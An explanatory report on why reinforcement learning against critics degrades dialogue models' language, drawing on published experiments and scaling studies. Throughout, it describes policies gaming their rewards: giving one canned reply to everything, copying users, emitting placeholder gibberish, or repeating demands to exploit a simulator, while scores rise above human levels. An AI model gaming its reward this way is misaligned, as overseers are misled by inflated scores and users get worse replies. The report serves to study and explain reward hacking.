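# Why reinforcement learning against critics can degrade a dialogue model's language

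## How does online reinforcement learning train a dialogue model, and what does a critic do?

A dialogue model is a language model that reads a conversation and writes the next reply. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the reply and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and receives a score for each. Training then adjusts the probabilities to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers use this to teach qualities that a model does not reliably learn from copying human text, such as helpfulness or a stable personality. A known risk is that scores can rise while the language gets worse, with replies becoming repetitive, canned or unintelligible.

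Dialogue models normally start with supervised training on conversations between people, which raises the probability of each word the human speaker used next. Every other word loses probability, whatever it would have meant, because the probabilities must sum to one. If a model is meant to play someone who owns a cat, supervised training does not treat "I have no pets" as worse than any other reply the human did not give. *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shea and Yu, 2023) says that systems trained this way are "never punished for uttering contradictions". They also lean towards safe replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) says that supervised models of that time often produced "I don't know" because it is frequent in human conversation and fits almost any question.

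Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes, bad replies included.

### One training step

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, trained a small model to keep to a persona, a short list of facts about the speaker. In one persona, the speaker drives a 2015 Honda Civic and has a cat named Tom.

The model being trained, called the policy, receives the persona and a message: "Do you have any pets?" It samples a reply word by word, perhaps "Pets? I've a cat named Tom." A critic then scores the reply. Here the critic is a classifier that compares the reply with each persona line and estimates whether the reply follows from the line (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The score is the classifier's highest confidence in entailment across the persona lines minus its highest confidence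 in contradiction. The reply about Tom should score near 1, a denial of owning a car near −1, and a greeting near 0. An update rule called the policy gradient then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of high-scoring replies more likely, and the updated model generates the replies for the next step.

The critic's standard comes from its training data. Song and colleagues trained their critic on sentence pairs from *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018), which counts two sentences as contradictory if the same persona would be unlikely to say both. For example, "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count as contradictory, although one person could be both. Song and colleagues tried two classifiers as critics, and the better one mislabelled about one test pair in nine.

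Scoring only finished replies doesn't show which words were responsible for the score. Song and colleagues therefore stopped at each word, sampled five different endings, scored all five and credited the word with the average. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many current methods instead give every token in the reply the same credit. The loop Lambert describes for large language models is otherwise much the same, usually with a deduction from the score (the KL penalty) for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model.

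### The objective and its gradient

In Shea and Yu's account, training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p_\theta(\tau)\,\bigl(r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\bigr)$$

The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they produce. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ is the conversation so far, the action $a_t$ is what the policy writes next, and the reward $r_t=r(s_t,a_t)$ is computed from the critics' scores. A trajectory $\tau$ is a complete run of states and actions, ending at step $T$, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is its probability under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum covers every possible trajectory, weighted by probability, so $J$ is the policy's expected total discounted reward.

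An action can be a single word or a whole reply. Researchers working on large language models often treat the whole reply as one action. The objective then simplifies to the expected reward $R(x,y)$ of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, as in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

To raise $J$, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest:

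$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[g_0\hat{Q}_0+g_1\hat{Q}_1+\dots+g_T\hat{Q}_T\right],\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything the policy might write, weighted by probability. The vector $g_t$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action chosen at step $t$ more likely, and $\hat{Q}_t$ is the estimated reward from that point on. A positive $\hat{Q}$ raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude makes the change stronger.

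The policy gradient formula relies on the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. This turns the gradient of an average over all possible replies, which are too many to enumerate, into an average that can be estimated from a handful of sampled replies. No gradient can flow from the score back to the policy through a sampled reply, because the reply is a string of discrete words, but the formula needs only the score itself. The critic therefore doesn't have to be differentiated, and it can be a classifier, a prompted language model or a person with a rating form.

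With few samples the estimate is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward, typically the average reward for that prompt, which steadies the updates without biasing them. The baseline matters for what the policy learns from any single reply. Suppose the policy chooses among just three replies to the question about pets:

| Reply | Probability | Score | Score minus average (−0.1) | Expected push |
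|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've a cat named Tom." | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 | +0.22 |
| "No, I never had any." | 0.3 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.27 |
| "Good question!" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.05 |

The last column multiplies the probability by the difference, because training acts directly on a reply only when the policy samples it. "Good question!" becomes more likely even though the critic gave it a score of zero, because that score was above the average.

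### Two meanings of "critic"

Reinforcement-learning texts use "critic" in a different sense. In actor-critic methods, which Bista (2026) covers alongside policy gradients in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given point. Lambert uses the word in that sense for the extra network that predicts a value at every token. This network supplies the baseline by learning to predict the reward, but it does not determine the reward.

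In this report, as in research on persona dialogue, a critic is anything that scores a reply during training, such as a classifier, a reward model (a network trained to predict which replies people prefer), a language-model judge or a human rater. The model that forecasts reward is called the "value function". The distinction matters because a second critic adds a new standard for replies to meet, and a second value function does not.

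### Whose replies, and how much conversation

The training described so far is online reinforcement learning. The current policy writes the replies, so each update changes what the critic scores next. If the policy happens to produce an odd phrase that scores well, it will write that phrase more often and be rewarded for it again. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded replies with rewards attached. Shea and Yu trained this way, on human-written replies that carried a reward of 1 if they followed from the persona and −1 if they contradicted it. Offline training takes less computation because the model doesn't generate replies during training, but the policy's own latest replies are never scored.

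A reward can cover a single reply or a whole conversation. Lambert explains that in the standard setup for large language models, the policy writes one reply to a prompt from a dataset and the episode ends, so the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. Li and colleagues instead let two copies of their model talk to each other for up to five turns and summed the rewards over the whole exchange. Human judges then compared the resulting model with the one from before this stage. On single replies they saw little difference, preferring the new model 40% of the time and the old one 36%. On whole conversations they preferred the new model 72% of the time and the old one 12%. The improvement therefore appeared mainly in whole conversations, which the reward covered. This method requires a simulated partner, whose own habits shape the training.

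### What degeneration looks like

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used "degeneration" for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Their models had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and the problem came from always searching for the most probable continuation. Here, the term refers more narrowly to a drift during reinforcement learning in which the replies get worse while the reward holds steady or rises.

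The most obvious form of degradation is unintelligible text. Lambert lists nonsense, sudden switches of language and floods of special characters among the signs that a training run has gone wrong. Repetition is another form. In one conversation that Li and colleagues printed, two copies of the model keep asking each other "How old are you?" and "What's your name?", and answering "Twelve" and "Daniel". Their reward penalised a speaker for repeating itself from one turn to the next, but this loop took more than one turn to repeat.

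A policy can also settle on one canned reply that is good English and suits nearly every prompt. Openers such as "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model", which Lambert lists among the signs of over-optimisation in early chatbots, are a mild version of this. Finally, a policy can repeat the other speaker's words. Li and colleagues show two speakers exchanging "See you later" without end, though their model had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

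Supervised models already repeat themselves more than people do, before any reinforcement learning. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that 62% of one such model's predicted next tokens had appeared in the preceding 128 words, against 49% in human text. Finding loops in a model after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the training caused them, unless someone also checked the model it started from.

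### How researchers measure it

Perplexity is the commonest automatic measure. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability a language model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 30 means the model was on average as unsure as if it had to pick among 30 equally likely tokens. Gibberish generally scores high. The trouble is at the other end, because loops are very predictable and score low. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, and that lower is not better. Copying slips through as well. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, collected six-token stretches in which a model had given every token a probability of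 at least 0.9, and about a fifth of them repeated the prompt. They also found stretches with high perplexity that made perfect sense.

Papers use "perplexity" for two different quantities, which makes them hard to compare. One is computed on the text a model generates. The other is computed on human replies and measures how poorly the trained model predicts them. Shea and Yu quote a figure of the second kind, about 5.8 for Meta's open chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a set of human conversations. A low value on this second measure does not guarantee that the model's own replies are good.

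Diversity counts detect repetition that perplexity misses. Researchers usually use distinct-2, which divides the number of different word pairs in a model's replies by the total number of words or word pairs. Three replies of "See you later" contain nine words and only two different pairs, so they score 2/9 when the total is counted in words. Random words score well on distinct-2 because they keep producing new pairs, although they do badly on perplexity. Researchers can also count distinct whole replies, which detects a policy that always gives the same answer but misses one that changes a single word each time.

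Human ratings come closest to measuring what people care about, but they are noisy. When Song and colleagues had five judges rate replies on a three-point scale, agreement was only moderate. The judges marked most of the sampled replies neutral on persona consistency, the quality the training targeted, and the result was not statistically significant. A small human evaluation can therefore miss a real difference between two models. None of these measures is reliable on its own, and the more convincing experiments report at least two that err in opposite directions.

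### The claim under examination

Shea and Yu wrote that the critics in online reinforcement learning must reward persona consistency and also strongly enforce fluency, because the model will degenerate without fluency constraints. They argued that this requires either several separately trained critic models or human critics during training, both of which are expensive. They cited Song and colleagues and a 2022 price negotiation study by Verma and colleagues for the claim about degeneration.

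## Why does raising a critic's score make the language worse?

Two faults can cause the degeneration that Shea and Yu described. The reward may not measure fluency, so nothing in training preserves it. Or the critic may give inaccurate scores to text unlike its training data, and a policy optimized for high scores will learn to produce text that the critic overrates. The two faults often occur together, but they need different fixes.

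### Rewards that leave fluency out

Grammar affects a consistency critic's score only by accident. A policy that starts out fluent therefore stays fluent only as long as the changes that raise its score don't happen to harm its grammar.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. A machine maximises a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still raise its score by giving up a little of a missing attribute to gain more of one that counts, so the state would not be final.

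The loss may not show at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. Total value rose, levelled off and then fell. The same happened whichever pair they rewarded.

The theorem applies to dialogue only to the extent that fluency competes with whatever the critic rewards. In short replies it often does, because words like "a" and "called" make a sentence readable but add little evidence about the cat, and they take up space that another "Tom" could fill. Where there is no such competition, training against the critic neither protects fluency nor pushes it down.

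### Critics that misjudge unfamiliar text

A trained critic is reliable, at best, on the kind of text it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the kind of replies used for its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's replies. Stronger optimisation can widen this gap because the policy moves towards replies that nobody labelled.

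Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then trained a policy to score well with a proxy. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

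$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ how quickly that benefit wears off. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more training before quality declines. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

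Gao, Schulman and Hilton attributed the fall in quality mainly to the critic's failures outside its training data. In their example, longer answers were always better among the labelled replies, so the critic keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the critic doesn't explain the fall. If the critic's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, replies with higher scores would still be better on average, and the policy would improve, though less than its score suggested.

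More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The true improvement grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. The smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ limits the improvement, so moving the policy further than the data supports gains nothing and risks a decline. When data is the limit, doubling the improvement requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

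The two faults can look the same. A critic trained only on grammatical replies never learned to mark down a broken one, which could count as a missing standard or a blind spot. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a flawless judge who answers only the critic's question. Asked whether a reply agrees with the persona, this judge might accept a string of persona keywords. In that case, a more accurate consistency critic would not help, and the reward would need something else to protect fluency. If the judge would reject the string, a critic that accepts it has made an error, which better training data might correct.

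Consistency critics can make errors because entailment classifiers like the one Song and colleagues used are surprisingly insensitive to word order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words of each sentence pair a hundred different ways. For 98.7% of the pairs in one standard test set, a strong classifier gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version. When it had classified a pair correctly in its normal order, it also gave the correct label to 71% of the shuffled versions on average. Two human experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs that the classifier had got right, and their accuracy was 58% and 38%.

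Researchers have found ways to repair this fault. When Sinha and colleagues trained the classifier to give maximally uncertain predictions on shuffled sentences, the 98% figure fell to 33% with no loss of accuracy on normal ones. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained classifiers to mark shuffled text as invalid, which also made them much more sensitive to word order. Both repairs address a fault the researchers already knew about, but a policy in training can come across faults that nobody has identified.

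### How a policy reaches text that nobody wrote

A policy that writes one token at a time can in principle produce any string of tokens, because the usual output formula, softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) uses a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, which allows about $8\times10^{26}$ strings of six tokens, almost none of them sensible English. A chatbot that picks from a list of human-written replies can choose badly, but it can't produce gibberish that isn't on the list.

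The critic was trained on only a tiny part of that range, so its score everywhere else is an extrapolation. Even the largest training set Aouad and colleagues built held only 300,000 comparisons.

Training can also produce strange replies gradually. If one extra persona word raises the score slightly, the policy learns to add it, and the altered replies become the starting point for the next change. The same parameters produce the replies to every message, and Choshen and colleagues point out that an update made in one context can change the probabilities in another. A phrase that raises the score after one message may therefore become more likely after all of them.

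### Four replies to one question

This example uses invented numbers. The persona is "I have a cat named Tom", the question is "Do you have any pets?", and the policy has only four possible replies. The expected push is calculated as in the previous section's table, with a starting average score of −0.22.

| Reply | Starting probability | Consistency score | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, a cat called Tom" | 0.30 | +0.6 | +0.246 |
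| B: "No, never" | 0.50 | −0.8 | −0.290 |
| C: "What about you?" | 0.199 | 0 | +0.044 |
| D: "cat tom cat my cat tom" | 0.001 | +0.95 | +0.001 |

Training maximises the expected score:

$$J=0.6\,p_A-0.8\,p_B+0\,p_C+0.95\,p_D$$

This is a weighted average of the four scores, so it can't exceed the largest, 0.95, and it reaches 0.95 only when $p_D=1$. The policy that maximises it therefore answers "cat tom cat my cat tom" every time. The size of D's lead doesn't matter, so a score of 0.61 would have given the same result. A correct critic would not preserve variety either, because plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the top-scoring reply. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls this problem "distribution collapse".

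The policy gets there indirectly. At the start, training pushes A up about 210 times as strongly as D, because the policy produces A 300 times as often. To see the whole path, suppose that each round of training multiplies every reply's probability by $e$ raised to the power of its score, then rescales the four probabilities to sum to one. This rule is a simplification, and the ordinary policy gradient raises the probability of rare replies more slowly.

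| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 19.9% | 0.1% | −0.22 |
| 5 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 21.5% | 0% | 0% | 78.5% | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | 0.95 |

Over the first five rounds, the contradiction disappears, correct answer A takes over, and anyone reading the replies would agree that they are improving as the score rises. A keeps becoming more common as long as its score of 0.6 is above the average. Once the average passes 0.6, training starts to remove A, but nothing in the score shows this change.

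Large models show the same pattern in answer quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training run on medical questions in which the reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. The training score and an independent "gold" score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the training score climbed to 72%, and by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240.

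### How one lucky reply grows

The table of rounds treats training as a smooth process. In practice the policy learns from samples, and at the start it produces D about once in a thousand draws. When a rare reply does turn up, the update is large. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, showed that the gradient from a single token is roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. Tokens that the policy was almost certain to choose barely change it, while unlikely ones change it a great deal. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times the size of the full one. (The full gradient can be smaller than one of its parts because contributions from different tokens partly cancel.)

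A rare reply usually goes unchanged because it is seldom sampled, but it gets a strong push when it is. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes the updates to unlikely tokens as weak because it averages over all draws, including the many in which the token never appears.

Such a push can build on itself. In the four-reply example, with a deliberately large step size of 1, drawing D once raises its probability from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and drawing it again raises it to about 2%.

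A simulation by Choshen and colleagues suggests that a reply as rare as D could stay rare throughout a normal training run. Their policy chose a single token, with a reward of 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten that were most likely at the start and 0 for the rest. The tokens that were already likely gained probability first. The best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps.

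Choshen and colleagues also found that a policy became more concentrated on its most likely tokens even when every token earned the same reward. They suspected that this sharpening, rather than the reward's content, explained much of the improvement others had reported in machine translation. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tested this and found that translation scores could improve without extra sharpening. So the reward does steer the policy, but the update rule itself may cause some loss of variety.

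### Six dialogue metrics used as rewards

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, tested whether a real chatbot learns to give replies like D. Their policy was BlenderBot, an earlier version of the Meta chatbot mentioned above. Their critics were six trained metrics, models that other researchers had built to rate a reply from the conversation alone. ATT estimates whether a human wrote the reply. BlenderLM measures how likely the reply is under BlenderBot's own language model. MAUDE is a general quality score. The other three are versions of USR: a retrieval score for whether the reply belongs with the conversation, a masked-language-model score for how predictable its words are, and a full score that combines them.

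Deriu and colleagues trained BlenderBot against each metric on each of three conversation datasets: DailyDialog (everyday conversation), Empathetic Dialogues (emotional experiences) and PersonaChat (people playing personas). Each run lasted 15 epochs of 500 updates, and the update rule contained no fluency constraint. They repeated every run ten times and reported results from the one with the highest reward.

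For all 18 combinations of metric and dataset, the policy ended up using one of three strategies. In 13 of them, it gave the same reply whatever the user had said. In three, it copied the user's words, sometimes with a short preface. In the other two, it filled in a template with words from the conversation.

Replies that were absurd in context could still score highly. One user said that a presentation at work had gone well and that being so prepared had built their confidence. The policy's reply denied that it had gained confidence and added "i'm sorry to hear that". USR's full score for this reply was 9.07, against an average of 7.61 for human replies in that dataset. The policy trained against MAUDE responded to news of a business meeting by asking "What kind of car did you get?" and scored 0.99 out of 1.

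The next table gives the average score of each winning strategy, followed by the average for human replies.

| Metric | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT | 0.435 vs 0.0006 | 0.731 vs 0.120 | 0.813 vs 0.0024 |
| BlenderLM | 0.239 vs 0.183 | 0.333 vs 0.264 | 0.250 vs 0.153 |
| MAUDE | 0.985 vs 0.898 | 0.976 vs 0.942 | 0.933 vs 0.951 |
| USR retrieval | 0.998 vs 0.928 | 0.994 vs 0.891 | 0.977 vs 0.927 |
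| USR masked | 0.505 vs 0.409 | 0.912 vs 0.384 | 0.852 vs 0.267 |
| USR full | 7.091 vs 7.904 | 7.240 vs 7.611 | 7.542 vs 7.512 |

The degenerate strategy scored higher than human replies in 15 of the 18 cases. The exceptions were USR's full score on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, and MAUDE on PersonaChat. The table lists scores for a simplified version of each strategy, such as one fixed sentence applied to every conversation. The trained policies varied a little more, and they scored above the human figures in two of the three exceptions, averaging 8.67 on USR's full score for Empathetic Dialogues and 0.98 on MAUDE for PersonaChat.

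The remaining case is USR's full score on DailyDialog, where the policy reached 7.65 against 7.90 for humans. Deriu and colleagues also scored a program that only copied the conversation so far, and it got 9.43. On the other two datasets, copying also beat the human average on this metric by more than a point. A policy may therefore fail to exploit a critic only because training didn't find the critic's flaw.

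Deriu and colleagues plotted one run in which the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92, while the share of conversations receiving the same reply rose from zero to 94%. The policy's language-model loss, which they took as a sign of its uncertainty in choosing words, fell from about 4 to about 0.5. Partway through, the loss rose again and the repeated reply became less frequent. They interpreted this as the policy leaving one strategy to search for another.

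### What agreement with human ratings leaves untested

Researchers usually validate a metric by checking that its scores rise and fall with human ratings. Deriu and colleagues ran this check on 600 to 800 replies per dataset, written by people and ordinary chatbots. USR's retrieval score did well, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.61. However, repeating the user's own words received a retrieval score of 0.998 on DailyDialog. Among ordinary replies, sharing words with the user is probably a fair sign of relevance. But the correlation was measured only on the kinds of reply in the sample, and optimisation led the policy to produce other kinds.

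ATT had the most extreme failure, but it is weaker evidence for this point because ATT measured quality poorly on DailyDialog and PersonaChat even before anyone optimised against it. Its correlation with human ratings was only 0.15 on DailyDialog and slightly negative on PersonaChat, and it scored human replies there close to zero.

ATT's failure is informative because its developers built it specifically to resist attack. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a generator to fool the classifier, retrained the classifier on the generator's output, and repeated the cycle. Early attackers succeeded with broken English, such as a mock-biblical sentence in reply to "Why does anything exist?". After about 30 rounds, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 75% against every attacker trained up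 to that point. BlenderBot still fooled it with strings of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words. Training against one set of attackers on Reddit conversations had not protected the metric from a different policy on different data.

Newer critics have the same weakness. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark scored some gibberish above answers from GPT-5, although it gave random tokens low scores. Policies have also exploited simulated users and language-model judges.

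### Why a grammar check would have missed most of it

Only the replies optimised for ATT looked like D. For the other five metrics, every fixed reply was grammatical English. One reply optimised for BlenderLM told the user that something sounded like a lot of fun and asked about their spare time. BlenderLM is close to a fluency measure, since it rewards text that is probable under a language model, and optimising for it produced a fluent sentence that would suit almost any conversation.

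Later reward models have similar biases. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that come to concentrate their probability on a narrow set of "safe" but unhelpful replies. A critic that checked each of these replies for correct English would pass them.

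Diversity counts like those in the previous section can detect these strategies because they cover many replies. Deriu and colleagues combined such counts with measures of how much the policy copied from the conversation. With fixed thresholds, these measures identified the strategy in 13 of the 18 cases. In the other five, the researchers had to read the replies and judge for themselves, because the policy kept varying the wording of what was essentially one reply.

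## How badly has language broken down in experiments?

The metrics in the previous section scored the wording of each reply. Many dialogue systems are instead rewarded for a result, such as a good price or a booked train, regardless of wording. The result usually depends on a user simulator, a model that plays the human during training. A policy can learn to say whatever gets that result from the simulator, much as BlenderBot learned to say whatever scored well on a metric.

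### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built a game in which two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, totalling 10 for the full set. The players chat, then each states the deal, and both score zero if their answers conflict or they give up. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 games between people and trained a small recurrent neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, having it play against a copy of itself and using the points it scored as the reward.

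"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" reports that when reinforcement learning updated both copies of the negotiation model, their messages drifted away from human language. The paper does not measure this drift. It probably happened because two players who learn together can settle on any code that closes deals. The researchers therefore froze one copy, which had learned only from human games, and used it as the simulator. They also made one supervised update on human games after every four reinforcement updates.

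With both measures, perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that even this rise might come from different bargaining decisions rather than worse language. For example, a policy that has learned to hold out assigns lower probability to human messages that accept an offer. Few of the people who later played against the models seemed to notice that their partner was a machine.

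| Model | Points against simulator | Deals with simulator | Points against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 57.2% |

The model's score comes first in each pair. The model with planning drafts ten candidate messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the one with the best expected result.

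Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score by 1.7 points against the simulator but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The reward-driven models tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulator than on people, who often preferred scoring zero to giving in. The model with planning also often opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Its English was readable, but people reached fewer deals with it, a problem that did not appear in games against the simulator.

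### From 109 replies to five

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) repeated the experiment with a different recurrent network and the same four-to-one mix of updates. The policy's average score against the simulator rose from 3.75 to 7.61, and perplexity on human messages rose from 5.23 to 8.23. The number of different replies it used across all the test negotiations fell from 109 to 5.

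The policy had learned to keep demanding the hat and the ball until the simulator gave way. In one game that Zhao and colleagues printed, it produces "I need the hat and ball" three times. The simulator, for which the hat is worth 6 points, replies that it needs the hat but then accepts four books worth 4 points, and the policy scores the full 10.

Each of these sentences is good English, so this is the canned kind of degeneration. The supervised updates did not prevent it. Lewis and colleagues had not counted distinct replies, so their policy may have been almost as repetitive.

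### Higher success with unreadable replies

Zhao and colleagues saw a much worse breakdown on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations in which users ask for information and book things such as train tickets. They had no user simulator for this dataset, so their policy wrote the system's reply at every turn of a recorded conversation, and the user's recorded turns stayed the same whatever it wrote. A script checked whether the replies provided all the information the user requested, and this success score was the reward.

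The next table compares ordinary word-by-word training with latent actions, the alternative that Zhao and colleagues proposed. BLEU measures how much a reply's word sequences overlap with those of the human reply, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Task success | Perplexity on human replies | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 60.96% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Word-level, after | 79.07% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
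| Latent actions, before | 57.36% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Latent actions, after | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

The human replies in the dataset scored 82.3% on task success. By that measure, the word-level policy had nearly reached human level.

The dataset uses placeholders for details such as train numbers and times. In one test conversation, the user wants to leave on a certain day and arrive by a certain time. The word-level policy replies, with placeholders in capitals: "TRAIN is leaving PLACE on DAY on DAY on TRAIN TRAIN COUNT TRAIN leaving". The script checked for the right kinds of information, and the policy learned to list as many as it could. This is the same failure as "cat tom cat" in the previous section's four-reply example, but in a real system.

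The word-level policy in the table had no supervised updates during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version with one supervised update for every hundred reinforcement updates. That version answered the same user with a grammatical sentence about the departure time and an offer to book a ticket. Its perplexity and BLEU were better, but its task success stayed lower.

### Reward within a perplexity budget

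A single pair of final scores depends heavily on when training stops. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a plot of the whole trade-off, the language constrained reward curve. At each checkpoint $i$ during training, they recorded the perplexity $p_i$ on human test replies and the average reward $R_i$. For every perplexity budget $x$, the curve gives the best reward among the checkpoints that stay within it:

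$$y(x)=\max_{i:\,p_i<x} R_i$$

The curve climbs steeply at the left if the policy earned its reward while still predicting human replies well, and only further right if the reward came at the expense of language. On MultiWOZ, the latent-action policy, with 79.2% success, fits within a budget of 6, while the word-level policy with about the same success needs a budget above 17.

The curve never falls, because a larger budget still includes every earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't show what happens when a run gets worse on both measures. It also relies on perplexity on human replies, so it doesn't resolve the question Lewis and colleagues raised about strategy. It doesn't measure variety either. In the negotiation game, you couldn't tell from the perplexity of 8.23 that the policy had only five replies left.

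### Training the choice and leaving the words alone

The latent-action method splits the policy into two parts. An encoder reads the conversation $c$ and chooses a latent action $z$, a code that roughly represents what to say. A decoder turns the code into words. In the best versions, the code has ten symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, codes. Nobody assigns meanings to them. Both parts learn together from human conversations, and reinforcement learning then changes only the encoder:

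$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_t\mid c_t)\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the discounted reward from turn $t$ onwards, minus a baseline. Word-level training has a term like this for every word, so a conversation of $T$ turns with $U$ words each contains $T\times U$ choices that might have earned the reward, compared with only $T$ for latent actions. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the decoder, so a code that produced a normal sentence before training still does afterwards.

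In the negotiation game, the latent-action policy's score rose from 2.65 to 7.27, slightly below the word-level policy's 7.61. The latent-action policy's perplexity rose from 5.35 to 6.14, and its number of distinct replies rose from 58 to 202. It asked what the partner wanted and varied its offers. On MultiWOZ, it told the same user when the train would leave and arrive and offered to book it. Its language still got somewhat worse, with BLEU falling by a third.

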